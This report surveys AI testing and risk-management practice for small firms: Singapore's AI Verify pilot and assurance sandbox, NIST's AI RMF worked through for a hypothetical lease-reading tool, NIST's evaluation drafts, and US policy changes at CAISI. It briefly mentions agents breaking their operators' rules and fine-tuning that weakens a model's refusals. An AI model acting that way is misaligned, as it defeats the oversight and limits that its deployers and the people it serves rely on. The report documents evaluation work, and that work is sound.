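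Only five of the 17 exercises used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as offensive content or insecure code. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), on a public health chatbot, concludes that fixed test sets cannot capture how a particular application behaves. Testers therefore wrote questions for the specific product, simulated unusual users or attacked it with hostile prompts. In 13 of the 17 exercises, it was difficult to find or make suitable test data. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, had to supply example prompts on local religious, racial and cultural sensitivities before its tester, AIDX, could generate attacks. AIDX could then calculate how often the attacks succeeded, but the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) notes that this rate was hard to interpret without similar chatbots for comparison.

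About four-fifths of the exercises used a language model as a judge, and about as many used human reviewers, often to check the judge. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, Leigh Bates of PwC warned that a judge may favour answers from its own family of models, though PwC had not seen this in its tests. The foundation also found that companies seriously underestimated how much time their own experts would need to choose risks, write correct answers and decide what to fix.

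Most of the tests used only a few hundred cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks. In another guest article, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI puts the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence at about 10,000. The correct number is about 92,000. A company that ran 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

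### One hospital's test, from start to finish

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built a tool to summarise colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on the tissue removed. A version of Anthropic's Claude picks out facts from both reports, such as the number, size and type of polyps. It then recommends follow-up under American clinical guidelines, so a mistake could bring a patient back at the wrong time.

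The hospital wanted to use the tool widely without having staff check every summary. It already had an automatic score from a popular open-source metric but doubted that the score matched a doctor's judgement. A general metric like this may give every fact equal weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps can still score well.

Its tester, the consultancy SoftServe, checked the tool's facts and recommendations separately. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports with correct answers from its own experts, and changed the tool's prompt so that the tool listed eight key facts in a fixed format. SoftServe wrote the guidelines' decision rules as a Python program. SoftServe could then compare both the facts and the recommendations with the experts' answers without using a language model as judge.

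SoftServe also checked the tool's answers for contradictions. If the tool reported no adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, it should not also give a size for the largest one. Its recommendation should also match the one the Python rules give for the facts it reported. A final test would have checked the experts' answers for the same kind of contradiction, but SoftServe did not run it during the pilot. This left a gap, because a mistake in the experts' answers would count as a mistake by the tool.

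The scores are confidential, but the lessons from the test are public. The tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because another fact led to the same advice. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors, which could have changed the advice for a slightly different patient. Some disagreements arose because the test's Python rules left out certain unusual cases. SoftServe also thought that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than asking for all eight at once, but it seems to have used the two methods on different texts, which may explain some of the difference.

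The work took the two teams about 30 hours and cost very little in model fees. SoftServe suggested that the tool quote the passage behind each fact, so a doctor could check it quickly, and that it send low-confidence cases to a person. It also judged 100 reports too few to capture the variety of real ones. If the tool had got 95 of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. With 950 right out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 93% to 96%.

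The case study does not report whether the hospital adopted these suggestions or went ahead with unchecked summaries. The hospital entered another application, a chatbot for junior doctors on clinical guidelines, in the programme that followed.

### The sandbox and the accredited testers

Singapore's assurance programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and has no end date. The AI Verify Foundation introduces a deployer to possible testers, and the deployer and its chosen tester agree commercial terms. They have three months to finish the tests and write a case study. Under the rules in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay confidential, and neither body certifies the product. An application must also teach the organisers something new, so another ordinary customer-service chatbot might not qualify, even if its developer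 needed help.

The AI Verify Foundation (2026) reported in May that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, and its website still gives those figures. The total appears to include the pilot, since the pilot's 17 applications and the 13 in the latest group add up to 30. If so, the sandbox itself completed tests of 13 applications in its first ten months.

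Some of the newer tests are more demanding than the pilot's. *Chatbot for Children and Youths*, a sandbox case study, covers MangaChat, which offers early emotional support to users aged mainly 7 to 17. Its chatbot has four stages, from opening conversation to crisis response, and AIDX tested each stage for the risks most likely to arise there. AIDX used 1,070 prompts to test for harmful content and leaks of private data. It also varied how a user might mention suicide to check whether the crisis response stayed consistent. The model used to judge the chatbot's replies identified plainly unsafe ones but was less reliable on emotionally subtle ones, so people reviewed all the automated results.

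This took AIDX about 20 working days. Knovel Engineering spent 25 days testing Earlybird's accounting agents, while Earlybird itself spent three, according to *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*. This is a good arrangement for a small company if someone else pays the tester. IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for introductions, and in 2025 they were working towards paying part of testers' fees. One condition would be testing in Singapore, which makes the funding less useful to foreign firms.

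A company that hires its own tester also needs to know which testers are competent. The foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and named the first five firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot, and four of them carried out nine of the 13 tests in the latest sandbox group. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page, assessors examine a firm's technical methods, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do. It does not certify the products the firm tests.

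### Who takes part

The foundation doesn't publish participants' sizes, but roughly ten of the 30 applications seem to come from small or young companies. Besides MangaChat and Earlybird, these include CheckMate, which runs the scam-checking service, and several suppliers of business software. Four come from banks or similar firms: Standard Chartered, UOB, an unnamed European financial institution and the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank. Changi General, the only hospital, appears twice. The rest include government agencies, the drug company MSD, a property developer, a retailer and an airport operator. Many of these organisations could have hired a tester without the government's help.

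About half of the pilot's 33 organisations were based outside Singapore, in Europe, North America, Hong Kong and Taiwan. No participant came from mainland China. But many of the foreign participants were testers, such as Britain's Advai and France's PRISM Eval. The sandbox excludes tests of models on their own, so a small lab that trains a model can enter only a product built on it.

Foreign firms may benefit most from the local knowledge. The Kasikornbank team and Vulcan tested an internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Another team tested a customer-service chatbot for sensitivities about religion, race, politics and royalty, and the AI Verify Foundation concluded that companies cannot simply copy filters from one setting to another. Developers in Southeast Asia would struggle to find such tests in a Western test library.

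Many more organisations belong to the foundation than take part in its tests. TechNode Global reported that the foundation launched with more than 60 general members, including Adobe, DBS, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the Chinese AI company SenseTime. None of these five is among the named participants in the pilot or the latest sandbox group. By 2025 the foundation had about 200 member organisations.

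The written Starter Kit has evidently spread further than the Moonshot software, and there is little evidence of Moonshot's use even within the programme. Ten of the pilot's testers used their own proprietary platforms, and the others used custom scripts or libraries they already had. The sandbox's organisers ask participants who could have used Moonshot but didn't to explain why. AIDX tested MangaChat with its own products but took its list of risks from the Starter Kit, and Knovel did much the same for Earlybird.

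There is even less evidence from outside the programme. In *Testing for Trust*, a post for the software company Spritle, Chandrasekaran found the Starter Kit surprisingly familiar after 14 years in quality assurance. That is encouraging, because a small firm is likely to have ordinary software testers. But Chandrasekaran had only reviewed the guide, and no developer outside the programme appears to have published safety results from Moonshot.

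### Volunteers, vendors and missing risks

Companies volunteer for the sandbox, so its participants are probably more careful than most. A developer with an embarrassing product can stay away, and one that does badly need not publish its score. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the pilot's results either. That is defensible, since they wanted to learn how to test, and banks and hospitals would probably not have joined if regulators could read the results. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from comparing a product before and after testing. Changi General, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS all came back with later applications, which suggests that they found testing useful but is only weak evidence that it made their products safer.

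The testers also have a commercial interest. The sandbox offers them introductions to potential customers, and its organisers warn that a firm that has already worked for free may want to be paid next time. The published case studies tend to make both sides look good. Earlybird's, based on about 100 documents, says that AI-assisted accounting has reached "strong operational maturity" but gives no error rates. TechEdt's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* reports that Resaro has promoted its own five-level rating method using cases that include work from the pilot. Company auditors also depend on fees from the firms they examine, and accreditation gives testers some reason to protect their reputations. A stronger check would be for the foundation to sometimes repeat a test and compare the results. The AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next* reports that participants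 in the pilot wanted standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result.

Singapore's tools barely cover catastrophic risks. None of the Starter Kit's five risks concerns whether a model could evade human control, or help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Moonshot's benchmark for harmful content includes some questions about weapons of mass destruction, but it tests whether a chatbot answers improperly, not whether the answer would help an attacker. This is reasonable for most application developers. A bank's assistant is much more likely to misstate a fee than to help with a weapon, and the company that trained the underlying model is better placed to test for weapons risks. The agent kit goes somewhat further, since an agent that ignores its permissions could do serious damage.

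The division of labour fails when a firm fine-tunes an open-weight model, because the original developer's test results may no longer apply. The firm could pass every test it chose from the Starter Kit without finding out that fine-tuning had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

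## The NIST risk framework and its use by smaller firms

NIST's guidance covers firms that fine-tune models, a group that Singapore's tests can miss. It advises developers to evaluate a model again after fine-tuning and check that its safety controls have not been weakened. This advice is among more than 200 suggestions that accompany the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary method for finding and handling the risks of AI systems. NIST published the framework in January 2023 and is now revising it on White House orders. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as suitable for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. The framework is free to use, but a small firm has to work out which parts apply to its product and find the staff time.

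### How the framework is built

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Each function has categories, which are broad outcomes, and each category has narrower subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk to accept | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system, its users and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
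| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about each risk, then monitors and responds | 4 | 13 |

In one category under Measure, for example, the organisation evaluates its systems for trustworthy characteristics. The category has 13 subcategories, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. For fairness, the organisation should evaluate bias and document the results, but NIST does not specify a test or an acceptable score.

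NIST expects most users of the framework to set up the Govern function first and then move to Map, but they can take the functions in any order and use only some of the subcategories. It stresses that the framework is not a checklist and says users should repeat the process as the system changes.

In July 2024, NIST published its supplement for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. It names 12 risks. Several concern misuse or harmful output, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking, disinformation, hateful content and sexual abuse imagery. Others are closer to an ordinary company's problems, including leaks of personal data, bias, copyright infringement, users who trust the system too much, and faults in components bought from suppliers. The other two are environmental damage and confabulation,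 NIST's term for false output that a system presents with confidence, which most people call hallucination.

Each suggested action has a code that ties it to a subcategory and labels for the risks it addresses, so a firm worried about privacy can search for the actions with that label. The coverage is uneven because the public working group behind the Profile concentrated on governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure and ways to trace where content came from. Many of the actions concern watermarks and similar tracing methods, which are very important for a company that generates images but barely relevant to one that sorts invoices.

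The Profile is also dated. NIST deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Its discussion of biological weapons relies on early studies in which language models helped little more than a search engine did. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so developers should not take much reassurance from those studies.

### One risk in a 20-person firm

Suppose a firm of 20 people sells a tool that reads commercial leases and answers property managers' questions about them. The tool runs on a large lab's paid model, which the firm has connected to its customers' documents. The firm has six engineers, a part-time lawyer and no safety staff. Confabulation is the most obvious risk. If the tool invents a deadline for ending a lease, a customer could miss the real one and owe another year's rent.

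Under Govern, the firm decides who is responsible and what counts as good enough. The Profile suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance and making them part of the decision to release. The founders give the head of product the power to block a release, and they set a limit of 2% wrong answers, a number they have to choose themselves.

Under Map, the firm writes down who will use the tool, the limits of its knowledge and how much damage a mistake could do. It learns from customers that property managers rarely check an answer against the lease, and that many leases have amendments that change the dates. The Profile's labels are unhelpful at this stage, because an engineer who searches for confabulation will find no actions under Map. The most useful Map action, comparing output with known correct answers, is labeled only for information integrity.

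Under Measure, the lawyer writes 150 questions and their correct answers. An engineer who did not build the tool runs the test, since NIST recommends involving people other than the system's front-line developers. The Profile also warns against judging a system by anecdotes, such as a successful sales demonstration, and suggests checking the sources the system cites. The tool gets 12 questions (8%) wrong, and eight of those involve amended leases.

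Under Manage, the firm can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. It changes the document search to fetch amendments along with the original lease and makes the tool show the clause behind each answer. It tells customers what kinds of error remain, gives them a way to report mistakes and names someone who can switch the tool off. It also monitors the underlying model, which the lab may update without the firm's approval.

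The improved tool makes two mistakes on 150 new questions, an error rate of 1.3%. That is under the limit, but the true error rate could plausibly be almost 5%. The firm could claim with 95% confidence to have met its limit only if the tool had made no mistakes. The Profile recommends thresholds but gives no method for working out how many test questions they require.

A rough estimate of the staff time for this first pass is 150 hours, or four weeks' work for one person.

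| Function | Main work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Meetings, a short policy and a rule for releases | 15 |
| Map | Talking to customers, describing uses and failures | 20 |
| Measure | Two sets of questions and answers, test runs, marking | 70 |
| Manage | Fixing the search, notices to customers, error reports, shutdown plan | 45 |

The estimate for Measure is in line with Singapore's pilot, where many tests took 50 to 100 hours. Eight hours of monitoring a month and four retests of 15 hours each would bring the first year's total to about 300 hours. The firm should also deal with privacy, security, users' over-reliance and its dependence on the lab. If the shared groundwork halves the time needed for each of these four, the year's total is about 900 hours, or half of one person's time.

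Most firms of 20 could spare that time, but the hours have to come from people with the right experience. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the Profile's actions may require experience in governance, system design and testing. In a firm this small, two or three engineers probably have most of that experience, and they also have to build the product. It therefore matters which actions the firm selects. Working through all 200-odd suggestions once, at three hours each, would take at least 600 hours, and much of that time would go on risks its product does not pose.

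### Technical guidance on testing

NIST has since published more technical documents that fill some gaps in the framework. The most useful to a small firm is probably AI 800-2, a draft on benchmarks that software can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* suggests that such tests may particularly suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

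AI 800-2 has three parts. In the first, the evaluator decides what the test is meant to establish and chooses benchmarks to match. In the second, the evaluator designs the test, runs it and looks for bugs. In the third, the evaluator analyses the results and reports them with suitable qualifications. The lease firm could follow the same order with its own questions, though it would still need its lawyer to write the answers.

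A Princeton University group's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft focuses too much on accuracy. It draws on more than 500 test runs with 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. Over that period, the models became steadily more accurate but only marginally more reliable. The group wants evaluators to run each task several times, reword the instructions and report how serious the failures are.

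Repeating tasks can reveal a large difference between products with the same score. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 30, while the second has a 70% chance of completing any task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first will complete 70 tasks all five times, but the second will complete only about 17 that consistently (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A firm can warn customers about the first agent's 30 known weak points, but it can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

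The Princeton group also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answers can distort some measures of reliability more than accuracy. An agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if its answer is marked wrong. When the group removed tasks with known marking errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. The lease firm should therefore have someone check the lawyer's answers before it concludes that the tool is unreliable.

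AI 800-3, released in February 2026, deals with statistics. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces it, distinguishes between two things a score might mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, which is usually what a customer cares about.

Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy have different margins of error. Suppose a test has *n* questions and the model answers each one *k* times. Let *W* be the average variance between a model's repeated answers to the same question, and *B* the variance between questions due to their difficulty. In a simple version of the calculation, the standard error is √(*W*/*nk*) for benchmark accuracy and √(*B*/*n* + *W*/*nk*) for generalised accuracy. Repeating the questions shrinks only the *W* term.

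The lease tool got 92% of its first 150 questions right, so the total variance is about 0.074 (0.92 × 0.08), of which *B* might be 0.050 and *W* 0.024. If the firm asked every question five times, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points for benchmark accuracy but 1.9 points for generalised accuracy. Asking 300 different questions once each would reduce the standard error for generalised accuracy to 1.6 points, with fewer than half as many runs. A firm that wants to know how its tool will do on new leases should generally write more questions rather than repeat the ones it has.

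NIST also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. NIST applied it to 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% on both table and logic tasks, but they were more consistent on individual questions about tables. The method can give narrower margins of error, but it depends on more assumptions and requires someone with statistical training. A small firm can manage without it, because NIST found that the ordinary standard error, calculated from a simple average, is valid for generalised accuracy.

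AI 200-2 is for organisations that need to design their own tests. NIST calls its method the TEVV-Athlon, after the initials of test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes four stages in which an organisation builds an assessment from several events, each producing data on something it wants to measure. For the lease tool, one event might be the lawyer's questions and another a week of use by real property managers. The method applies to older statistical models as well as to chatbots and agents. Kelley describes a different approach in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, where NIST supplies the test data.

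The other documents are less suited to a small firm's needs. AI 800-1, listed as a second public draft on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page, advises developers of foundation models on managing deliberate misuse. That includes small labs that train their own models, but not firms that build on someone else's. NIST's November draft, SP 2400-801, concerns uplift. Measuring uplift generally means comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not. Few small companies could recruit enough participants for a dangerous task or supervise them safely.

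| Document | Written for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, misuse | Developers of foundation models | Second draft; comments closed March 2025 |
| AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | First draft, January 2026; comments closed in March |
| AI 800-3, statistics | Evaluators, developers and buyers | Published report, February 2026 |
| AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon | Organisations that design their own tests | First draft; comments closed October 2026 |
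| SP 2400-801, uplift | Evaluators who measure uplift | First draft, November 2026; comments close in February 2027 |

Some of NIST's newest work is aimed at the most advanced developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's rules without being told to. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A NIST draft (2026) on attacks against AI systems has a wider audience because it covers known attacks on agents and defences against them, and many small firms now sell agents.

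### What the surveys show

There appears to be no sound survey of how many small firms use the AI RMF. The best available studies cover either large companies' risk management or small companies' use of AI in general. Both use data from 2024, so they are not a reliable guide to current practice.

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024, asking senior executives which governance processes and protective measures their companies had in place. The survey excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million and targeted those that had already identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years. So even among large companies, the sample probably leans towards those that take responsible AI seriously.

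The Federal Reserve's Small Business Credit Survey covers US firms with fewer than 500 employees, including people who work alone. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) analysed the survey run from September to November 2024, which drew 13,608 responses. More than 8,500 of the respondents answered an open question on whether they were using or planning to use AI and, if so, which tools and why. About 40% were using it or planned to.

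That question did not mention NIST or risk management. Most reported uses were everyday ones, such as marketing and drafting text, though a few firms had built their own AI tools. Many firms that were interested in AI cited cost, a lack of staff time or uncertainty about how to introduce it as obstacles. One small medical practice wanted tools that complied with health privacy law but could find them only at prices meant for large enterprises. Firms that struggle to find time to adopt AI are unlikely to have weeks to spare for managing its risks. The 2025 survey had a full set of questions on AI, so it should at least give newer figures on use.

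Business groups expected this problem from the start. MeriTalk reported that at a conference in March 2023, less than six weeks after NIST published the framework, AI experts said most larger businesses were already working to implement it. But Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce said small businesses lacked the resources and the legal department to work through it. He offered no data, and the Chamber often argues against burdens on business, but his account is consistent with the staffing estimate for the lease firm.

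### How a voluntary framework gains force

A small firm may use the AI RMF because a law or a customer gives it a reason to. Under Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence against liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Because the Act refers to the latest version, NIST can change what the defence requires by revising the profile, without a vote in Texas.

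The Texas defence is probably less useful to a small firm than it sounds. Most of the act's prohibitions on private companies depend on intent, such as building a system in order to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. A firm whose lease tool makes an unintended error would not normally violate them. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company first gets 60 days to fix a violation. A customer who lost a year's rent would more likely sue for breach of contract or negligence, and the defence does not apply to those claims. Evidence of careful testing might still help the firm in court.

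Colorado's experience suggests that firms should not rely too heavily on such defences. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. It offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while following the AI RMF, the ISO standard for AI management or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, and continued to debate replacing it. A company that prepared for the 2024 wording should check the current statute before counting on that defence.

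Customers are likely to matter more than either state. The Profile advises organisations to assess their AI suppliers, keep lists of approved ones and write contracts that let them examine a supplier's processes. It also suggests asking suppliers to report serious incidents. If a large property company follows this advice, the lease firm will receive a questionnaire and will have to answer it to make the sale. Customers can therefore make a voluntary framework a condition of doing business with them.

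The small firm benefits somewhat from having one framework behind these questions. With 30 customers, it could face 30 differently worded questionnaires about testing, privacy and incidents, but it could take most of its answers from a single document arranged by NIST's four functions. At the 2023 conference, Evangelos Razis of the software company Workday predicted that the AI RMF would become a "common language" for AI, much as NIST's earlier framework had for cybersecurity. However, a questionnaire mostly shows that a supplier has a policy. A customer would learn much more about the lease tool by asking for the 150 questions and the results.

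Government buyers can have the same effect by writing requirements into contracts. NIST hopes that better evaluation will inform purchases, and it invited comments on AI 800-2 from procurement specialists. A buyer who understands the difference between benchmark and generalised accuracy can ask a supplier how the product performs on cases like the buyer's own, which would favour small firms that test their products well over larger firms with better marketing.

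NIST lists transferring a risk as one of the responses under its Manage function, and firms usually do this by buying insurance. An insurer that covers losses from AI errors could ask about thresholds, monitoring and shutdown plans before it sets a price. There seems to be no public evidence that following the AI RMF lowers a small firm's premium, so a firm should get a quote before budgeting for that saving.

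### Safer products or more documents

One complaint about the AI RMF is that it produces paperwork, and its wording partly supports this. About half of the 72 subcategories mention documents or documentation, including 15 of the 18 under Map. The lease firm could write a file for each subcategory and still release the version that was wrong 8% of the time.

The lack of fixed standards is a more serious weakness. Under one subcategory of Measure, an organisation is meant to demonstrate that its system is safe and that any remaining risk is within its risk tolerance, but it sets that tolerance itself. If the founders of the lease firm had chosen a limit of 10% instead of 2%, the first version would have passed, and their records would have looked just as orderly. The Texas defence has the same problem, since a company can follow the Profile faithfully and still set thresholds that are too generous.

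NIST's defenders can reply that the framework was meant to organise a company's own work, and that judging it as a safety standard would be unfair. NIST says the Core should help people discuss, understand and manage risks. One set of thresholds could not suit both a lease tool and a medical device. If the engineer who ran the lease test leaves, her successor will also need records to learn which questions she asked and why the firm accepted the remaining errors. NIST argues that documentation can improve human review and make teams more accountable.

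Both sides have a point, and there is little evidence on which effect is larger. No one appears to have compared similar products built with and without the framework. Reuel and colleagues, in one of the most extensive surveys of its kind, scored companies on the processes and measures that executives reported, not on whether the companies' systems caused less harm. Companies with more elaborate processes may also have riskier products, which would make a simple comparison misleading.

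For a small firm with nobody in charge of safety, most of the benefit probably comes from deciding who can stop a release, what error rate is too high, and how to switch the product off. Map also led the lease firm to talk to customers, which is how it found the problem with amended leases, though a good engineer might have found it anyway. These decisions and conversations would take only a fraction of the 900 hours. After that, another day writing test questions will often help customers more than another day writing documentation.

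NIST could learn more about the framework's effect by asking small firms that use it to record each time the process leads them to delay, change or cancel a release. Firms would note what they had found and whether their ordinary testing had already caught it.

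## How US political changes affected federal AI guidance

A small firm that follows NIST's framework depends on the officials who maintain it, who answer to the president. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has repealed the executive order behind the US testing institute, renamed the institute twice and told NIST to rewrite parts of the AI RMF. In June 2026 it reportedly ordered the institute to stop publishing its tests of AI models. The AI RMF and its supplements are still online, so firms have mainly lost future publications they could have expected, such as a revised framework and regular test results.

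### From Biden's order to CAISI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute the next month. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute continued to operate. The AI RMF did not depend on the order. Congress had called for the framework in a 2020 law, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and NIST published it nine months before Biden signed the order. NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile to carry out the order, but the profile also stayed online after the order was rescinded.

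In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September, although many observers had expected it to give up testing and promote the industry. Its priorities did change, and the five listed in slides that NIST (2026) presented in March do not mention safety: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

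In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. More than 16 months later, NIST has not released the revised version. The March slides listed the revision as future work, and in June NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described it as under way. Deleting a few references should not take that long. NIST may be planning wider changes, or it may have put other work first, since the plan named it in more than 25 actions.

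### Two directors and a classified test

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was CAISI's director for four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell's headline describes this more mildly, as a change of plan. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

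CAISI's role then seemed to be growing. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Later in May, however, the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new agreements. It gave no reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

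On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the central role in testing to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence.

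The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about the threshold. Small developers are even less involved, since they cannot run a classified benchmark and the order provides for sharing results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials reportedly thought the order had given a new group work that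 CAISI was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter asking Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide who sees the results, though the order's wording is ambiguous.

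Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over in the meantime and was still doing both jobs in November.

### What stopped and what continued

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), seems to conflict with NIST's website. NIST posted two assessments of Chinese models in July, and CAISI released draft guidance on measuring uplift 16 days after the story.

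Most of the conflict disappears once CAISI's reports on models are separated from NIST's guidance. The order the Journal described covered only the reports. Much of the guidance comes from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from CAISI and also responsible for the AI RMF. The laboratory's draft on designing tests came out on 7 August, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Another part of NIST released its draft on attacks against AI systems on 9 November, the day after the AP story.

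The July assessments are harder to explain, because CAISI had supposedly stopped issuing reports of that kind. No official appears to have publicly explained why they were released. One likely reason is that the AI Action Plan directs NIST to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models where appropriate. Such reports also reveal no American company's secrets, whereas CAISI's agreements with American developers provide for sharing results confidentially.

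NIST's list of AI news up to early December includes no newer model assessment, though the list may be incomplete. The AP's description therefore seems fair for CAISI's autumn model reports but too broad for NIST's work as a whole.

| Work | After the June 2026 order |
|---|---|
| CAISI's public reports on models | Paused in June; two on Chinese models in July; apparently none since |
| CAISI's unpublished tests of frontier models | Continuing in July |
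| The government's voluntary testing framework | Finished in August but not published |
| Guidance from other parts of NIST | Continued, with drafts in August and November |
| CAISI's own guidance | New documents in the autumn |
| Revised AI RMF | Unfinished |

Executive Order 14409 called for the voluntary testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised it in August without releasing it. A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Most small firms will never need to follow the framework because it is for makers of the most capable models,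 but a firm that builds on one of those models cannot find out what the government checked.

### What this costs a small firm

The 20-person firm with the lease-reading tool has lost very little of the guidance it already had. It can still download version 1.0 of the AI RMF, the Playbook of suggested actions and the Generative AI Profile. If NIST reorganises the framework, the firm will have to update its policies and its answers to customers' questionnaires to match. At 15 minutes for each of the 72 subcategories, that would take 18 hours, or 2% of the 900 hours the firm might spend on the framework in its first year.

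The deletions themselves would probably change little for such a firm. One of the six categories under Govern concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST will presumably rewrite or remove it. The instruction does not mention bias, which the framework treats as part of fairness. A firm that sells recruitment software therefore has no reason to drop its bias tests, and laws against discrimination apply regardless of NIST's guidance.

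The instruction to remove references to misinformation could also eliminate useful testing advice if NIST extends it to the Profile. Under Map, the Profile labels its advice to compare output with known correct answers only for information integrity, the risk category that includes misinformation. If NIST deleted that category and everything filed under it, the lease firm would lose one of the Profile's most useful suggestions for catching invented deadlines. The firm should keep the test in its own procedures even if NIST removes it from the Profile.

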